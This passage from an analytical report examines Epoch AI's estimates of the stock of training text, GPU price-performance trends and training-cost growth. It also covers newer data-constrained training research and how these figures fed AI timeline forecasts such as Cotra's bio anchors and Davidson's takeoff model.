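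Villalobos was more careful in 2024, when he told Live Science that he would expect "relative stagnation" if chatbots used all the available data and data efficiency did not improve further. The article's headline, *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026*, left out this conditional forecast and gave only the earliest year in the interval.

### What developers have used since

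Developers have passed Epoch's 2022 estimate of the stock of high-quality text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says it trained its 2026 V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. That is about 26 trillion words, nearly three times Epoch's median estimate and well above the top of its interval. DeepSeek's earlier V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. *Motif 3* (2026), Motif Technologies' report on a 314-billion-parameter model, gives a figure of about 12.5 trillion.

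The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch was estimating the stock of English text, while these datasets can include other languages, and a developer's token count can include repeated or synthetic text. Even so, the 2022 estimate was too low as a limit on what developers could usefully train on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts high-quality text on the public internet at about 10^13 tokens, close to Epoch's old figure, and says that models are approaching this limit, although DeepSeek's dataset is three times that size.

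The 2024 estimate has held up better so far. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens are about a tenth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. They are also fewer than Epoch's growth rate would suggest. If the largest datasets had 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grew 2.4 times a year, they would reach 58 trillion in 2026. Companies that don't publish their token counts may have used more. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, language datasets are growing 3.7 times a year, faster than either of its papers assumed. At that rate, a tenfold gap would close in less than two years.

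### Learning more from the same text

Researchers now study how to train models when data is scarce but compute is not. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how good a model they could make with unlimited compute. The standard approach of repeating the data and enlarging the model eventually failed because the models overfitted, learning the training text too closely and getting worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

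It helped to strengthen weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and discourages overfitting, to as much as 30 times the usual value. It also helped to train several models separately and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. Kim and colleagues estimated that, with unlimited compute, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination. They also trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83 percent of the benefit, so the final model need not be expensive to run.

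If a fivefold saving carried over to the largest models, it would equal nearly two years of dataset growth at Epoch's 2024 rate. That is far from certain, because Epoch's stock is 1.5 million times larger than the dataset in these experiments. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) also used ensembling and careful tuning. They reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 14 percent compared with earlier methods, but with only 100 million tokens.

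Some teams change the data or the training task instead. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes training a model to produce new text that stays faithful to a limited set of human-written text. Other teams have turned to diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage rather than always predicting the next one. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes these models as one response to the data shortage.

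The simplest option is still to read the same text again, and Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how well that works. They compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. On a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With more passes, the average value of the repeated tokens fell, and it reached half that of fresh ones after about

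2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D counts repeats. This comes to between five and six passes at the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, and between ten and eleven at 300.

These results offer a check on Epoch's allowance for repetition. With 5.5 passes over a dataset, the 4.5 extra passes are worth half as much as the same amount of fresh text, so the repeated dataset is equivalent to a fresh one about 3.3 times its size. At 300 tokens per parameter, the multiplier is about 5.8. Epoch's range of 2 to 5 therefore looks reasonable, though perhaps a little low for heavily overtrained models.

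But repeating data helps only up to a point. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predicted the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained on 5.3 passes through the data. Beyond that, within the range they studied, using more compute for a larger model or more passes made the result worse. They kept the training method fixed, so stronger weight decay or ensembling might move the limit. Their largest models also had only about 2 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion.

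## GPU price-performance, and its use in AI forecasting

The cost of training a model depends on how much computing power a dollar buys. Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its purchase price, in FLOP/s per dollar. For example, a GPU that costs $1,000 and runs at 10^13 FLOP/s offers 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. In 2022 Epoch AI published *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, who found that GPU price-performance had doubled about every two and a half years.

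A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. A 32-bit number (FP32) has about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number (FP16) about three. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so the same chip can process more of them per second. Neural networks usually train well with 16-bit numbers, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu relied on 32-bit speeds because they had 32-bit data for many more GPUs.

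### From two datasets to 470 GPUs

"Trends in GPU price-performance" merged two existing datasets, one of 223 GPUs from a research organisation called the Median Group and one of 413 GPUs from a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues. Cleaning reduced the 636 entries to 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. It removed duplicates and versions of a product with the same specifications. It also removed all GPUs from before 2006, because their listed speeds couldn't be checked against data sheets and because they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs. For another 20 GPUs, the paper discarded the listed 16-bit speeds as suspected errors, because they were about 60 times slower than the 32-bit speeds.

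They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of price-performance over time.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 32-bit | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| All with 16-bit data | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best price-performance each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |

Differences in doubling time matter over long periods. Over 15 years, price-performance grows about 68-fold if it doubles every 2.46 years, 150-fold if it doubles every 2.07 years, and 34-fold if it doubles every 2.95 years.

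Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years, based on the overall trend. The trend for machine learning GPUs was faster, but not significantly so, and it might reflect a change in what AI labs bought. If labs used to buy mid-range GPUs and later bought the best ones, price-performance in their papers would improve faster than the hardware itself. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu kept the overall trend even though the best GPUs each month improved significantly more slowly than GPUs in general. They considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible, a narrower range than the interval for machine learning GPUs alone.

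### Moore's law, Huang's law and Bergal's estimate

This rate of improvement is a little slower than Moore's law, if speed grows in line with transistor density. It is much slower than Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who described a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years. The comparison is loose because both laws concern chips rather than performance per dollar.

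Part of the gain claimed under Huang's law also comes from changes in what counts as an operation. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe a 2024 version of the law based on a claimed 1,000-fold gain in eight years. It compares 16-bit operations on a 2016 chip with 4-bit operations on a 2024 chip, and it includes the effect of sparsity, a feature that can double speed by skipping zeros. Going from 16 bits to 4 typically makes a chip about four times faster. Without the changes in precision and sparsity, the gain is about 130-fold, and the doubling time rises from 0.8 years to 1.1.

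Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also compared their result with a 2019 estimate by Asya Bergal, which they reported as a doubling every 4.4 years at 32 bits. But Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates a tenfold improvement in about 17 years, or a doubling every 5.1 years.

The 4.4-year figure looks like an arithmetic slip. Using release prices, AI Impacts found that the cost of 32-bit performance fell by 17 percent a year. A quantity that grows by 17 percent a year doubles in 4.4 years, but when a price falls by 17 percent, a dollar buys 1/0.83 = 1.20 times as much, so performance per dollar doubles in 3.7 years. The same mistake gives the other two figures that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu attributed to Bergal, 3.0 years for 16-bit operations and 1.8 years for a specialised kind of 16-bit operation, which should be 2.3 and 1.1 years. AI Impacts' own headline figures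 differ from both sets because it preferred the slower trends it found in the prices at which shops sold GPUs.

Epoch also goes too far in claiming that price-performance had improved considerably faster than earlier GPU studies generally found. Its table of earlier work has only two GPU studies, and one of them, by the Median Group, gives a shorter doubling time than Epoch's, at 1.5 years.

### What the measure leaves out

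Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used peak speeds. Training typically achieves 20 to 70 percent of peak, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. Low utilisation greatly affects the cost of training a particular model but has less effect on the trend. Even if typical utilisation had halved over 15 years, the growth rate would be off by only 0.02 orders of magnitude a year.

Memory is a more serious problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit computing speed per dollar rose by 41 percent a year in Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, while memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only about 8 percent a year. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory gets little benefit from faster arithmetic.

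The purchase price also leaves out electricity, cooling and the network that connects the chips. Leaving out electricity probably doesn't exaggerate the rate of progress, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per watt grew faster than performance per dollar. A bigger problem is that prices reflect demand as well as technology. AI Impacts attributed a 2017 rise in GPU prices to cryptocurrency miners. In a comment under *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, Epoch noted that developers seem to put raw speed and fast connections between chips ahead of cost-effectiveness.

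The choice of 32-bit speeds probably matters most. Nvidia added hardware support for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. Together these made 16-bit calculations roughly ten times faster, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Developers who moved from ordinary 32-bit operations to 16-bit tensor cores got that gain, but the 32-bit trend doesn't include it. Epoch's 16-bit check found no significant difference, but its interval was wide enough to include a doubling time of 1.7 years. By December 2023, Hobbhahn had concluded that hardware progress was faster after accounting for precision and tensor cores. Some of this gain can't be repeated indefinitely, because there is a limit to how few bits a number can use.

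Hobbhahn and Besiroglu released their code but said they couldn't publish their data, so outsiders could check the method but not the individual prices and speeds behind the 2.46-year doubling time.

### Measuring the chips that AI companies buy

Two newer estimates focus on AI hardware. They differ from the 2022 report in almost every methodological choice, so they are not simply updates of its estimate.

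| | Epoch AI, 2022 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 470 GPUs, including gaming cards | 24 AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's | Nvidia datacenter GPUs |
| Period | Released 2006 to 2021 | Sold 2023 to 2025 | Released 2007 to 2025 |
| Speed | 32-bit | Operations multiplied by bits per number | 32-bit or 16-bit, with tensor cores |
| Weighting | Each GPU equally | By spending | Each GPU equally |
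| Doubling time | 2.46 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years (32-bit), 2.0 years (16-bit) |

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by their total price. This weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so a bargain that few people buy has little effect. Performance was measured as operations multiplied by bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise a chip's measured performance. Epoch found that price-performance grew 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval for the doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

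Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. But Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016. That is a doubling every 1.7 years over a much longer period, though it compares only two chips.

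Epoch also priced Google's and Amazon's chips, which the companies mostly build for their own data centres, differently from Nvidia's. It counted what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, so their chips look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31 percent a year, almost the same as the 32 percent implied by Epoch's 2022 figure. The close match may be partly luck, because the two trends have different causes. In the datacenter study by Del Sozzo and colleagues, speed rose by 51 percent a year and release prices by 15 percent. In Epoch's older dataset, speed and speed per dollar rose at nearly the same rate, so average prices must have changed little.

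Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Epoch's hardware studies from 2023 and 2024 for giving seldom-used chips too much weight and for analysing tensor cores separately from ordinary circuits. They argue that the two kinds compete for space on a chip and belong in one trend. Their work is only partly independent of Epoch's, since they took some prices from Epoch's data and one of them, Neil Thompson, was among Epoch's first advisers. They left about a third of their GPUs out of the price analysis because they couldn't find reliable prices.

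For AI hardware, a doubling time of about two years now looks more accurate than the 2022 figure of 2.5 years. That figure was based on the 32-bit speed of GPUs in general, which it still describes.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The 2022 figures allow the same split between better hardware and higher spending as the ones Sevilla gave in 2024. Compute grew by about 0.63 OOM a year, and price-performance by 0.12. That leaves

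0.63 − 0.12 = 0.51 OOM a year

for spending and other factors, such as better use of the chips. In ordinary multiples, compute grew about 4.3-fold a year, hardware improved 1.3-fold and everything else contributed 3.2-fold. Better chips therefore account for about a fifth of the growth.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact hardware trend. A doubling time of 1.7 years, or 0.18 OOM a year, would raise the hardware share only to 28 percent.

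Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) also found growth of about 0.5 OOM a year, in the cost of training 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. It estimated each system's cost as

cost = training compute / (price-performance × utilisation × chip lifetime).

The report assumed that every chip ran at 35 percent of its peak speed and lasted two years. Two years is 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, so each FLOP/s of peak speed delivers about 2.2 × 10^7 FLOP over a chip's lifetime. If a dollar bought 10^10 FLOP/s, training GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, would use up about $1.4 million of hardware. Changing either assumption would change all the costs by the same factor and would not affect the growth rate.

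The report took its training compute from the 2022 dataset and its price-performance from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's trend, so the agreement between the two calculations is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI acknowledged that the growth rate followed from combining these two inputs. The report's second method used the prices of the Nvidia GPUs that trained 48 of the systems, and gave a growth rate of 0.44 orders of magnitude a year. This was a slightly better test, but it still relied on the same compute estimates and some of the same GPU data.

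"Spending" here means the share of the chips' lifetime that a training run uses up, so a company that runs the same chips for twice as long doubles its spending without buying anything. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* instead separates the sources of growth into longer runs, more GPUs and better GPUs.

For the most expensive systems, the cost report found much slower growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling every 18 months. It noted that early outliers such as AlphaGo Zero had lowered this rate, but still concluded that spending on the largest systems was growing more slowly. Its best-guess forecast applied the slower rate, starting from $380 million in 2025. At that rate, the cost of the largest training run would pass $233 billion, or 1 percent of America's 2021 GDP, in 2040.

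A year later, Epoch's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) put cost growth for the largest models much higher, at the equivalent of 0.45 OOM a year. At that rate, costs rising from the same starting point would reach $233 billion in 2031, nine years sooner.

### How long can hardware keep improving?

In late 2022 Epoch also tried to estimate when GPUs would reach physical limits. *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 GPUs to relate speed to the size of a chip's transistors and its number of cores, the units that do calculations in parallel. It projects both trends forward until transistors can't shrink any further, at about 0.7 to 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until the cores become too small to work well. The median projected dates for these two limits are 2030 and 2033,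 and speed levels off at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

The projection covers 32-bit speed without tensor cores, so it has little bearing on the operations that AI developers now use most. It also leaves out chips that stack circuits in three dimensions. By this measure, GPUs were already close to the lower limit in 2022, when Nvidia's RTX 4090 reached about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

*Predicting GPU performance* was meant to forecast performance per dollar, but its authors found future prices too hard to estimate, as they explained in a comment under the paper on LessWrong. Epoch AI did give a rough figure of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This appears to be the total for a whole GPU. A chip running at 10^14 FLOP/s for three years performs about 10^22 FLOP, so if it cost $1,000, the figure per dollar would be a thousand times lower.

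*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum post, forecasts accelerating growth rather than a slowdown. It argues that doubling times of two to three years come from looking at GPUs alone. The doubling time has been getting shorter on a plot that goes back to 1900 and includes mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes as well as chips. The post's curve puts the doubling time at 0.93 years in 2023 and implies a gain of about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with roughly tenfold under steady exponential growth.

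A commenter who had designed chips replied that progress was slowing. They said the last three 100-fold gains had taken six, nine and eleven years. Epoch's sales data so far also show slower progress than the post's doubling time of 0.93 years, which would have produced nearly an eightfold gain between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. The average AI chip improved only 2.5-fold per dollar over that period.

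### What forecasters did with the number

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was the most prominent forecast that depended on hardware prices. Cotra estimated how much compute it might take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and then asked when someone could afford that much. She assumed that compute per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wrote that their result was "very well in line" with that assumption.

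The agreement is weaker than it looks because Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time was a forecast for around 2025, while Epoch's was a measurement of the past. Cotra had estimated a doubling time of three to four years for roughly 2008 to 2018, so Epoch's data suggested faster progress than Cotra had thought. The data supported the forecast only if the trend continued.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn adapted Cotra's model, using a best-guess doubling time of 2.8 years for GPU price-performance. Even with slower hardware progress, his median date for having enough compute to train transformative AI was 2036, compared with about 2052 in Cotra's report. His other changes, including faster algorithmic progress and a lower estimate of the compute required, mattered more than chip prices.

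Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff builds on Cotra's and adds the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Epoch made an interactive version of it, which shows that Epoch's work was useful to a leading forecaster. But Davidson advised Epoch and, like Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder. Sevilla and colleagues had described Epoch's work as a close collaboration with Open Philanthropy. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley who makes his own AI forecasts, also endorsed Epoch. His endorsement is better evidence of interest from outside the two organizations, but it doesn't show that the GPU figure changed a forecast.

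Later critics used Epoch's data to test Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on a report card that John Crox compiled from Epoch's figures. Both forecasters had been close on the price of compute but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which made training about three times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times they had assumed. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

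Hardware prices could not have caused an error that large. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years instead of every 2.5, it improves 7.7-fold over five years instead of fourfold. In that time, algorithms that improve threefold a year become 243 times as efficient, compared with less than four times at Cotra's rate.
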